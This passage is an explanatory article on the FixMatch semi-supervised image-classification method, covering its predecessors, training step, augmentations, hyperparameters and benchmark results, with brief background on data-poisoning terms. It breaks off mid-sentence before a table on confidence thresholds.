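# FixMatch and confidence-thresholded pseudo-labelling: how the method works and why it is a target for data poisoning

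## What is semi-supervised learning, and where did FixMatch's two ideas come from?

FixMatch is a method for training image classifiers from a few labelled images and a large number of unlabelled ones. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) presented it in *FixMatch* as a simplification of increasingly complicated earlier methods from Google and elsewhere. During training, the model predicts a label for a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If the prediction is confident enough, the model is then trained to give the same label to a heavily altered copy.

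FixMatch is a form of semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a small labelled dataset together with a large unlabelled one. It combines two older ideas. Pseudo-labelling trains a model on labels that the model itself produced, and consistency regularisation trains it to give the same output for altered versions of one input. Nobody inspects the unlabelled images one by one, so FixMatch is a natural target for data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data.

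### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes an image and outputs a probability for each class. For a photograph of a cat, a classifier with three classes might output 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The highest probability, here 0.7, is the model's confidence. Confidence is not the chance that the answer is right, and a model can output 0.99 for cat when the picture shows a dog.

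Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce a loss, a score for how far the outputs are from the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For a label p and a prediction q, each a list of probabilities over the classes, it is

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

A hard label sets p to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, which reduces the sum to one term, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the labelled class. In the example, the label "cat" gives a loss of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and the label "horse" gives −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A soft label spreads its probability over several classes, which all contribute to the sum. The formula doesn't depend on whether the label is true, so if the photograph of the cat is labelled "horse", training will push the model towards predicting "horse".

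Labelling images takes work because a person has to look at each one and name what it shows. In medicine, the standard example, a label can require a slow analysis that draws on several experts (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019, *MixMatch*). Unlabelled data are often much easier to get, for instance by scraping the web or leaving a sensor running (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2022, *DoubleMatch*).

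Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) state in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* that unlabelled examples are useful only if what they reveal about the distribution of inputs is relevant to the classification problem. Otherwise, they do not improve predictions and can even make them worse.

### The test datasets

Researchers mostly test these methods on datasets that have labels already. They keep the labels on a small part of the training set, discard the others, and measure accuracy on the usual test images. Five datasets recur:

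- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour and 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, horse, ship and airplane.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of house numbers, and the class is the digit at the centre.
- STL-10 has 5,000 labelled images, 96 pixels square, from ten classes, and 100,000 unlabelled ones, some of which fall outside those classes.
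- ImageNet is a much larger and more complex collection of photographs, and semi-supervised experiments often keep the labels on 10% of it.

This procedure makes the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, observed that discarding labels from a finished dataset guarantees every unlabelled image belongs to one of the right classes. Someone who wants to recognise ten faces and collects random portraits from the internet has no such guarantee. In their experiments, performance could drop drastically when the unlabelled images came from a different mix of classes. They also noted that many studies of SVHN train on 1,000 labels but tune their settings on about 7,000 more, which a user short of labels would not have. Of the five datasets, only STL-10 includes unlabelled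 images from outside the labelled classes. Its makers designed it for semi-supervised learning, as Berthelot and colleagues note, and drew the unlabelled images from a slightly different distribution than the labelled ones.

### Pseudo-labelling

Pseudo-labelling descends from self-training, which Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien call probably the earliest idea for using unlabelled data in classification. They trace it to papers from 1965, 1967 and 1970. Self-training trains a classifier on the labelled data, uses it to label some of the unlabelled points, adds those points to the training set, and repeats the process with the enlarged set.

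The earliest of those papers, *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965), analysed a machine for detecting a fixed but unknown pattern. One version had a teacher, and the other used "its own output instead of a teacher". Only the version with a teacher converged to the optimal detector, but according to Scudder's analysis the other performed almost as well in any practical case.

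Later versions of self-training are more selective about which predictions they use. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) gives a general definition in which the classifier assigns pseudo-labels only to unlabelled examples whose margin, a measure of how clear-cut the prediction is, exceeds a threshold.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the idea to deep neural networks and gave it its current name. At every weight update, the network takes its most probable class for each unlabelled image as a hard label and trains on it as if it were true, so labelling and retraining no longer happen in separate rounds. The total loss is the labelled loss plus α(t) times the unlabelled loss. α(t) starts at zero and rises slowly to 3, because a high value early on would disturb training even on the labelled data. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network trained on 100 labels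 alone misclassified 21.89% of test images. Adding pseudo-labels for the remaining training images reduced the error to 16.15%, and adding unsupervised pre-training as well reduced it to 10.49%.

Lee explained the gain through entropy minimisation, an idea that Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, had put forward in the mid-2000s. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

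H(q) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has an equal share. The prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of about 0.80, while (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.11. Grandvalet and Bengio added the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled data, weighted by λ, to the training objective to penalise uncertain predictions. They argued that unlabelled examples are most informative when the classes overlap little. If a model's predictions are confident for most examples, the boundaries between its classes lie where there are few examples.

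Training on hard pseudo-labels has much the same effect. The loss on an unlabelled image is −log of the highest probability, so training can reduce it only by moving probability from the other classes to the most likely one. Grandvalet and Bengio showed that a form of self-training is the special case of their objective with λ = 1. They also suggested increasing λ slowly, as Lee's schedule does with α(t). On MNIST with 600 labels, Lee found that pseudo-labels cut the average entropy on the unlabelled images from 0.0349 to 0.0067.

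Lee's paper sets no confidence threshold for pseudo-labels, and its loss covers every unlabelled image, however low the confidence of the prediction. Sohn and colleagues mistakenly cite Lee for keeping only pseudo-labels above a threshold, and Oliver and colleagues also describe Lee's method as having one. Selecting pseudo-labels by confidence is part of the wider tradition of self-training, and Wallin and colleagues trace FixMatch's version of it to UDA, a 2019 method.

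### Consistency regularisation

A picture of a horse still shows a horse when flipped or shifted a few pixels. Supervised training has long used this fact through data augmentation, which randomly alters training images in ways that should not change their class. Consistency regularisation extends augmentation to unlabelled images by training the model to give the same output for two versions of an image, which doesn't require a label.

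Sohn and colleagues credit Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014) with first proposing consistency regularization. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) describes its simplest widely used form, the Π-Model, which is closely related to a method that Sajjadi and colleagues published the same year. Each training image goes through the network twice, with different random augmentation and different dropout (the random switching-off of units inside the network), so the two outputs differ slightly. The loss is the mean squared difference between the outputs, plus the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images. A model could reduce the consistency term to zero by giving every image the same output, which would be useless for classification. Laine and Aila therefore raised the term's weight gradually from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. They reported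 that if the weight rose faster, the network easily got stuck without learning any meaningful classification.

With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, their Π-Model had an error rate of 12.36%, against 34.85% for the same network without unlabelled data. Part of that gap came from a weak baseline. When Oliver and colleagues tuned the supervised model and the semi-supervised methods with equal effort, the Π-Model reduced the error only from 20.26% to 16.37%.

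The output of one noisy pass is a shaky target to train towards, and the next improvements tried to steady it. Laine and Aila's own answer was Temporal Ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and uses that as the target. The average for an image changes only once per pass through the data, which is slow when the dataset is large. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the weights of the network instead. Their method, Mean Teacher, uses two copies of one network. The student learns in the ordinary way. The teacher supplies the targets, and after each step its weights θ′ move a little towards the student's weights θ:

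θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ

For most of training α was 0.999, so the teacher changed slowly. On SVHN with 250 labels, the error rate was 27.77% with labelled data alone, 9.69% with Tarvainen and Valpola's version of the Π-Model, and 4.35% with Mean Teacher. They also identified the main hazard, which they called confirmation bias. The model generates its own targets, which may be wrong, and giving them too much weight keeps the model from learning anything new.

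By 2018, consistency looked like a better idea than pseudo-labelling. In the comparison by Oliver and colleagues, pseudo-labelling had the highest error of the semi-supervised methods on both CIFAR-10 (17.78%) and SVHN (7.62%).

### From UDA and MixMatch to FixMatch

Three methods from 2019 combined these earlier ideas. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced UDA, which changed the kind of alteration applied to images. UDA took the model's prediction on a weakly augmented image, such as one that had been cropped or flipped, and trained the model to match it on a strongly augmented copy, with heavy distortions of colour and shape. It skipped images when the model's confidence was below a threshold of 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, or 0.5 on ImageNet.

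UDA used sharpened soft labels as its targets. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between probabilities, commonly by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 0.5, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.91, 0.07, 0.02). As T approaches zero, the result approaches a hard label.

MixMatch averaged the model's predictions over two weakly augmented copies of an image, sharpened the average, and then trained on blends of pairs of images and their labels, a technique called MixUp. When the same group tried strong augmentation in MixMatch, training failed to converge. They explained that predictions on heavily distorted copies disagree too much for their average to be meaningful. Its successor, *ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), therefore took its target from one weakly augmented copy and trained the model to match that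 target on up to eight strongly augmented copies. It also added distribution alignment, which rescales the predictions so that, over many images, each class is predicted about as often as it appears in the labelled data.

| Method | Copy that supplies the target | Copy the model trains on | Form of the target | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model | Weak | Weak | Soft | None |
| Mean Teacher | Weak | Weak | Soft, from averaged weights | None |
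| UDA | Weak | Strong | Soft, sharpened | 0.8 or 0.5 |
| MixMatch | Weak, average of two | Weak | Soft, sharpened | None |
| ReMixMatch | Weak | Strong, several copies | Soft, aligned and sharpened | None |
| FixMatch | Weak | Strong | Hard | 0.95 in most experiments |

FixMatch's main ingredients were all in use before 2020. UDA already had both the confidence threshold and the pairing of weak with strong augmentation. Sohn and colleagues replaced the sharpened soft labels with hard ones, as in Lee's method. They also removed MixUp, distribution alignment, ReMixMatch's side task of predicting how far an image had been rotated, training signal annealing (UDA's schedule for using its labelled examples), and the gradual increase in the weight of the unlabelled loss. They describe FixMatch as a substantially simplified version of UDA and ReMixMatch, and it had lower error rates than both on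 most of the benchmarks they tried.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular input. A backdoor is a broader attack, a planted behaviour that any input can set off if it contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch of coloured pixels. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign. A backdoored model may behave normally on images without the trigger, so its clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary test images, can still be high. An attacker who controls only unlabelled images has no labels to falsify, and so has to make the model assign wrong labels itself.

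## What happens in one FixMatch training step?

FixMatch recomputes its pseudo-labels at every training step, and a full run has 2²⁰ steps, a little over a million. In each step, it takes a batch of labelled and unlabelled images, computes one loss for each group, adds the two losses, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the total. The numbers below come from the experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10, for which Sohn and colleagues used almost the same settings. They used different settings for ImageNet, described later in this section.

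### Drawing the batch

Each batch has B = 64 labelled images and μB = 448 unlabelled ones, where μ = 7 is the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images. The unlabelled pool also includes the labelled images without their labels, so the same image can appear in both parts of a batch, once with its true label and once with a pseudo-label.

FixMatch always reserves 64 places in a batch for labelled images, so they come up far more often than their share of the data. A random draw of 512 images from CIFAR-10 with 250 labels would include only two or three labelled ones. In *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch*, Martí i Rabadán, Bujwid and colleagues (2022) compared the usual over-sampling with uniform sampling. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, over-sampling reached 83.44% accuracy and uniform sampling 73.90%. With 4,000 labels, the difference was only 0.05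 percentage points. Training six times as long also closed the gap at 40 labels. Uniform sampling then finished slightly ahead (86.59% against 85.40%), though individual runs varied by more than that. Over-sampling helps most early in training, when the model has few reliable pseudo-labels and depends on the true ones.

### The labelled loss

The labelled loss is ordinary supervised training. The model predicts class probabilities for a weakly augmented copy of each labelled image, and the loss is the average cross-entropy between the true labels and the predictions:

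ℓₛ = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ, f(weak(xᵢ)))

Here xᵢ is the i-th labelled image in the batch and pᵢ is its hard label. weak(·) applies a random weak augmentation, f(·) is the list of class probabilities the model outputs for an image, and H is the cross-entropy defined earlier.

### The unlabelled loss

For each unlabelled image uᵢ, the model makes one prediction on a weakly augmented copy and another on a strongly augmented copy. The first prediction, qᵢ = f(weak(uᵢ)), supplies the pseudo-label. FixMatch compares its highest probability, the confidence, with the threshold τ = 0.95. If the confidence reaches τ, the most probable class becomes a hard label, q̂ᵢ. The loss for the image is then the cross-entropy between that label and the prediction on the strongly augmented copy. If the confidence falls short of τ, the loss for the image is zero. In symbols:

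ℓᵤ = (1/μB) Σᵢ 𝟙(max(qᵢ) ≥ τ) · H(q̂ᵢ, f(strong(uᵢ)))

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The sum runs over all 448 unlabelled images. The total loss is

ℓ = ℓₛ + λℓᵤ

where λ, the weight of the unlabelled loss, is 1 throughout training.

The same network makes all of these predictions. In Google's published code, *fixmatch.py*, the 64 labelled images, 448 weak copies and 448 strong copies go through the network together, for a total of 960 images per step. The code treats the pseudo-labels as constants when it computes the update (a stop-gradient), so the update moves the prediction on the strong copy towards the label from the weak copy, never the reverse.

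### A worked example

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the model outputs (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for the weakly augmented copy of an unlabelled image. The confidence of 0.97 is above the 0.95 threshold, so the pseudo-label is "cat", or (1, 0, 0) as a list of probabilities. The model outputs (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for the strongly augmented copy, so the loss for this image is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51.

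The effect on the model depends on the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the network's outputs changed a little. A network first computes a raw score zₖ for each class, known as a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient on the logits is the prediction minus the target. Here that is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score for cat and lowers the other two, dog more than horse. If the logits moved by these amounts, the prediction on the strong copy would become about (0.741, 0.184, 0.075). A real step changes the logits indirectly by updating the weights, and each image contributes only a small part of that update.

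The table compares this image with other cases. The losses and gradients are for a single image, before the division by 448.

| Prediction on weak copy | Target | Prediction on strong copy | Loss | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | Hard: (1, 0, 0) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.51 | (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10) |
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | Soft: (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.54 | (−0.37, 0.28, 0.09) |
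| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | Hard: (1, 0, 0) | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.03 | (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01) |
| (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | Hard: (1, 0, 0) | (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | 2.30 | (−0.90, 0.85, 0.05) |
| (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | None | Any | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

A soft label would have produced nearly the same gradient as the hard one. The main difference is that the soft label's gradient reaches zero once the prediction on the strong copy matches (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), while the hard label's gradient keeps pushing the probability of cat towards 1. At a threshold of 0.95, converting a prediction to a hard label adds at most 0.05 to the probability of the top class, so the choice between hard and soft labels matters less than it would without a threshold.

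The third and fourth rows show which images have the most influence. The gradient is close to zero when the model is already confident about both copies, and largest when it confidently predicts one class for the weak copy and a different class for the strong one. FixMatch therefore learns mostly from images that the model can classify after a light alteration but not yet after a heavy one.

In the last row, FixMatch ignores the image because the confidence is only 0.80, even though "cat" may well be correct. UDA, whose threshold on CIFAR-10 is 0.8, would have used the image.

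If the picture in the first row actually shows a dog, the loss and gradient are the same as if it showed a cat, and the step trains the model to classify a distorted picture of a dog as a cat.

### How rejected images dilute the loss

The formula for ℓᵤ divides the summed loss by 448, the number of unlabelled images in the batch, including those below the threshold. If 56 images (one in eight) pass the threshold and each has a loss of 0.51, the unlabelled loss is 56 × 0.51 / 448, or about 0.064. Averaging over only the accepted images would give 0.51, the same as if all 448 had passed with that loss.

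As a result, the unlabelled loss has little influence when few images pass the confidence threshold. Martí i Rabadán and colleagues point out that earlier methods achieved a similar effect by gradually increasing the weight of this loss.

The division also fixes each image's weight in the total loss. A labelled image contributes 1/64 of its loss, and an accepted unlabelled image contributes 1/448. An accepted image therefore has a seventh of the weight of a labelled image, however many others pass the threshold. If all 448 pass, the two groups have equal weight.

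### Weak and strong augmentation

Weak augmentation flips the image horizontally half the time and shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction, which is four pixels on a CIFAR-10 image. Sohn and colleagues left out the flip on SVHN because mirror images of most digits are not digits.

Strong augmentation was harder to design for training with few labels. An earlier method, AutoAugment, searches for a good combination of distortions by training many models on labelled data. Berthelot and colleagues report that the search used 4,000 labels for CIFAR-10, which is too many when the classifier itself is supposed to need only 40. Sohn and colleagues instead tried RandAugment and CTAugment, which both choose distortions at random.

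*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the search to two numbers, N and M. For each image, it picks N transformations from a list of 14, all equally likely, and applies them with a common strength M. With N = 2, there are 14² = 196 possible sequences. FixMatch uses the same 14 transformations but draws the strength at random from a set range at every step, which Sohn and colleagues found worked better for semi-supervised training.

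Some of the transformations change the image's geometry by rotating it up to 30 degrees, slanting it, or shifting it by up to 30% of its width or height. Others change the colours, for instance by reducing the contrast, cutting the number of brightness levels (posterising), or inverting every pixel above a certain brightness (solarising). Brightness can be reduced until the image is almost black. One of the 14, identity, leaves the image unchanged.

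CTAugment, which Berthelot and colleagues developed for ReMixMatch, adjusts the strength of the distortions during training. It applies two randomly chosen transformations to each image. For each transformation, it divides the range of possible strengths into bins and gives every bin a weight m, which starts at 1. When it distorts images for training, it uses only bins whose weight is above 0.8. To update the weights, it distorts a labelled image with strengths chosen at random and measures how closely the model's prediction q still matches the true label p:

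ω = 1 − (1/2L) Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ|

L is the number of classes. CTAugment then changes the weight of each bin it used from m to 0.99m + 0.01ω. If a certain rotation often makes the model misclassify labelled images, the weight of that bin should fall until CTAugment stops using it. The factor L in the published formula is probably a misprint, because with ten classes it would keep ω at 0.9 or above, so the cut-off at 0.8 would never exclude a bin.

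After either method, FixMatch applies Cutout, which blanks out a square at a random position. DeVries and Taylor (2017) introduced it in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* to make networks use the whole image and rely less on a few distinctive details. Their first version covered the parts of the image that produced the strongest responses in the network, such as heads or legs, but random squares worked equally well. On CIFAR-10 they used squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image. The square's centre can be anywhere in the image, so part of the square may fall outside the border. DeVries and Taylor found this critical for good performance, and suggested that the model needs some examples in which most of the image is visible.

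After all these distortions, many of the strong copies no longer look like ordinary photographs from the dataset.

### The built-in curriculum

At the start of training, the network has random weights. With ten classes, it gives each class a probability near 0.1, so no image reaches the 0.95 threshold and the unlabelled loss is zero. For a while, FixMatch is just supervised training on a few labelled images. As the model learns from them, it becomes confident about some of the unlabelled images, usually the easier ones, and starts training on those too. That makes it confident about more images, which it then trains on as well.

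Sohn and colleagues suggest that this amounts to a "free" curriculum, a training schedule that begins with easy examples and adds harder ones later. They found that they didn't need to raise λ gradually, as Laine, Aila and others had done, and think the threshold may be the reason.

Later measurements fit this account. *Fast FixMatch* (Chen, Dun and Kyrillidis, 2023) reports the share of unlabelled images that passed the threshold during a short run, which used about 1.5% of the computation of a full one. With 250 labels, an average of 63.6% passed on CIFAR-10 and 49.5% on SVHN over the run, and the share was lowest at the beginning. Sohn and colleagues found that 98.13% passed by the end of a full run on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels.

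FixMatch gains most of its accuracy early in training. In Chen and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, it reached 50% accuracy after 39 epochs, 80% after 187 and 90% after 678, but needed about 15,000 to reach its final accuracy. An epoch here is roughly the computation needed to pass 50,000 images forwards and backwards through the network. The model is therefore already fairly accurate for most of the run, and trains on nearly all the unlabelled images.

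Martí i Rabadán and colleagues used the hidden true labels of CIFAR-10 to check the pseudo-labels during training. The predictions that passed the threshold were consistently more accurate than the model's predictions as a whole. The first stage went slowly with few labels and uniform sampling. The unlabelled loss then had no effect for the first 100 epochs, and accuracy was barely better than chance.

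The curriculum orders images by the model's confidence, which is only a rough guide to whether a label is correct. FixMatch therefore trains on confident mistakes and leaves out correct predictions that fall below the confidence threshold. In *FlexMatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) objected that a fixed threshold ignores a considerable amount of unlabelled data early in training, and proposed thresholds that adapt as it proceeds.

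### Updating the weights

After computing the total loss, FixMatch updates the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss on the current batch. With momentum of 0.9, each update also includes most of the previous one, which smooths out differences between batches.

The size of the updates depends on the learning rate, which falls over the run according to a cosine schedule:

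η cos(7πk / 16K)

Here η = 0.03 is the initial learning rate, k is the current step and K = 2²⁰ is the total number of steps. The rate is about 0.023 halfway through the run and 0.006 at the end.

FixMatch also uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages the network from fitting the few labelled images too closely. In Google's code, it is a third term in the loss, equal to 0.0005 times half the sum of the squared weights. Sohn and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.001 for CIFAR-100, where the network is larger.

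At the end of each step, the code moves a running average of the weights 0.1% of the way towards their current values, so the average mostly reflects the last few thousand steps. FixMatch uses the averaged network only to measure accuracy. It computes pseudo-labels with the current weights, unlike Mean Teacher, which uses an averaged network to produce its targets.

### The ImageNet settings

Sohn and colleagues changed many of these values for ImageNet, where they kept the labels on 10% of the images and used RandAugment for the strong copies.

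| Setting | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images per step | 64 | 1,024 |
| Unlabelled images per step | 448 (μ = 7) | 5,120 (μ = 5) |
| Threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Weight of unlabelled loss λ | 1 | 10 |
| Weak augmentation | Flip (except SVHN) and shift | Flip, after a random crop |
| Initial learning rate | 0.03 | 0.4, after a gradual increase over 5 epochs |
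| Learning rate schedule | Cosine | Divided by 10 at epochs 60, 120, 160 and 200 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 (0.001 for CIFAR-100) | 0.0003 |
| Length of training | 2²⁰ steps | 300 passes through the unlabelled images |

The lower threshold admits less certain predictions, which the hard labels then exaggerate more, turning a prediction of 0.7 into a 1. The higher λ also gives each pseudo-label more influence. On ImageNet, the loss on an accepted unlabelled image has a weight of 10/5,120 in the total, twice the 1/1,024 for a labelled image. On the smaller datasets, its weight is only a seventh of a labelled image's.

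### How often the model trains on each image

Over 2²⁰ steps, FixMatch draws 2²⁰ × 448 unlabelled images, or about 470 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each one is drawn about 9,400 times, with new random augmentations each time. The model trains on the image whenever its prediction on the weak copy passes the threshold. An image that an attacker adds to the unlabelled data is drawn as often as any other unlabelled image, so it has just as many chances to be trained on. Labelled images are drawn even more often. With 250 labels, each appears about 268,000 times in the labelled part of the batch.

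All this repetition means FixMatch needs a lot of computation for its size. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full run takes about 15,400 epochs, whereas supervised training on CIFAR-10 reaches the best accuracies within a few hundred. *USB* (2022), a benchmark for semi-supervised learning, reports that evaluating FixMatch on the full set of tests in an earlier code library, TorchSSL, takes about 335 GPU days (days of work for one graphics processor). Starting from a pre-trained network reduces the computation considerably. On image tasks, *USB* found that pre-trained vision transformers, a newer type of network, needed about 200,000 steps instead of the million used in the earlier set-up, with no loss of accuracy.

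Later work has kept FixMatch's basic step more than its long schedule. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (Yuan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) still builds on the same pair of losses, with a weakly augmented copy of each image for the pseudo-label, a strongly augmented copy for training and a confidence threshold. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026) uses the same batch sizes, initial learning rate and cosine schedule as FixMatch, but only 2¹⁸ steps. Over that many steps, each image in an unlabelled set of 50,000 would still appear about 2,350 times.

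## How accurate is FixMatch, and which parts of the design matter?

On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels (25 per class), FixMatch misclassified 5.07% of the test images, compared with 41.92% for the same network trained on those 250 images alone. With 40 labels, the error rates were 11.39% and 64.53%. These results were among the best available when Sohn and colleagues reported them in 2020. By 2022, the best methods had come so close to the accuracy of training with every label that *USB* left CIFAR-10 and SVHN out of its benchmark.

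### The 2020 results

Earlier papers often compared methods that used different networks and training settings. Sohn and colleagues reimplemented every method in one codebase, with the same network and optimiser for each dataset. They used a Wide ResNet (a type of convolutional network) with 1.5 million weights for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and larger networks for CIFAR-100 and STL-10. They trained each method on five folds, each with a different set of labelled images.

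The table gives average error rates in per cent. RA and CTA stand for RandAugment and CTAugment. The supervised models also used CTAugment, so strong augmentation alone doesn't explain the gap between them and FixMatch.

| Dataset and labels | Supervised (CTA) | UDA | ReMixMatch | FixMatch (RA) | FixMatch (CTA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 64.53 | 29.05 | 19.10 | 13.81 | 11.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 41.92 | 8.82 | 5.44 | 5.07 | 5.07 |
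| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13.64 | 4.88 | 4.72 | 4.26 | 4.31 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 79.79 | 59.28 | 44.28 | 48.85 | 49.95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 54.23 | 33.13 | 27.43 | 28.29 | 28.64 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 35.30 | 24.50 | 23.03 | 22.60 | 23.18 |
| SVHN, 40 | 43.05 | 52.63 | 3.34 | 3.96 | 7.65 |
| SVHN, 250 | 15.06 | 5.69 | 2.92 | 2.48 | 2.64 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 7.69 | 2.46 | 2.65 | 2.28 | 2.36 |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 19.86 | 7.66 | 5.23 | 7.98 | 5.17 |

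The unlabelled images help most when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, they cut the error rate by 53 percentage points with 40 labels and by about 9 points with 4,000 labels.

FixMatch's lead over ReMixMatch was often small. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the paper, praised the method as simple and efficient but listed the similarity to previous results as a weakness. That criticism seems fair for most rows of the table. The largest gap is on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, but the standard deviation across folds there was 3.35 points for FixMatch with CTAugment and 9.64 for ReMixMatch.

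### CIFAR-100 and distribution alignment

ReMixMatch did better on CIFAR-100 with 400 or 2,500 labels. To find out why, Sohn and colleagues added parts of ReMixMatch to FixMatch, and found that distribution alignment mattered most. It multiplies the model's prediction q for each class by a ratio, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

q̃ₖ ∝ qₖ × (share of class k among the labels) / (average recent prediction for class k)

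Suppose cat, dog and horse are equally common among the labels, but the model's recent predictions average 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for horse. The correction then changes a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.55, 0.26, 0.19). This makes it harder for an over-predicted class to pass the confidence threshold and easier for an under-predicted one.

FixMatch left out distribution alignment for simplicity, but adding it reduced the error. In the hardest CIFAR-100 setting, with 400 labels, the error fell from 49.95% to 40.14%, below ReMixMatch's 44.28%. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, it fell from 11.39% to 9.47%.

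### STL-10 and ImageNet

The choice of strong augmentation mattered more on STL-10, where the error was 5.17% with CTAugment and 7.98% with RandAugment. With RandAugment, FixMatch did slightly worse than UDA. Some of STL-10's unlabelled images belong to classes outside the labelled set, so the low error with CTAugment means that FixMatch can tolerate some irrelevant images. The experiment doesn't show how many, because their share was fixed.

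On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, FixMatch had a top-1 error of 28.54%, meaning that its most probable class was wrong for that share of images. This was 2.68 percentage points lower than UDA's top-1 error. For 10.87% of images, the correct class was not among FixMatch's five most probable classes. S4L, a method that adds a self-supervised task, had a lower top-1 error of 26.79%, but needed two extra rounds of training to reach it. After the first round, its error was 30.27%.

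With only 1% of the labels, FixMatch did not train well on ImageNet without distribution alignment. Its top-1 error was still 67.1% with distribution alignment and with the threshold changed to 0.9 and the weight of the unlabelled loss to 3.

### One label per class

Sohn and colleagues also trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with ten labelled images, one per class. They drew four such sets at random and trained four models on each. Accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, with a median of 64.28%. It varied less among models trained on the same ten images, ranging from 61% to 67% for the first set and from 68% to 75% for the second.

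This suggested that some images make better examples than others. The FixMatch paper tested this by taking an existing ranking of the CIFAR-10 training images from most to least typical of their class, dividing it into eight groups, and drawing one labelled set from each. Median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images and 65% with images from the middle of the ranking. With the outliers, training failed and accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing.

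The ranking came from models trained on all the labels, so it can't help someone who has only ten labels. The results still show how much FixMatch depends on its labelled images, since every run used the same unlabelled images. Li, Tu and Zhang (2021), in *[Re] Reimplementation of FixMatch and Investigation on Noisy (Pseudo) Labels*, repeated the experiment with the ten most typical images and reached 84.41%, close to the best original run.

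### How much the results vary between runs

Two FixMatch runs on the same labelled images can reach very different error rates, because the random seed changes the network's initial weights, the order of the images and their augmentation. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on one set of 40 CIFAR-10 labels and got error rates of 5.46%, 6.17%, 9.37%, 10.85% and 13.32%. On SVHN, two runs had error rates of about 2.4% and the other three about 6.3%.

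The standard deviation of the five CIFAR-10 runs is about 3 points, nearly as large as the 3.35 points across folds. With four labels per class, the seed may therefore matter as much as the choice of labelled images. With 250 labels, the standard deviation across folds is 0.33 points.

*fixmatch pytorch*, an independent implementation, has a similar spread in accuracy. Its five runs with 40 labels reached 91.81%, 91.29%, 89.51%, 91.32% and 79.42%. Its developer blames RandAugment for the variation and expects CTAugment to give steadier results, but the original experiments don't support this. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the two augmentation methods had almost identical standard deviations, and on SVHN the results varied more with CTAugment.

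### The confidence threshold

Most of the ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of the method, used a single set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels with CTAugment. FixMatch's error on this set was 4.84%. Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold and recorded the following percentages, with the pseudo-labels measured at the end of training:

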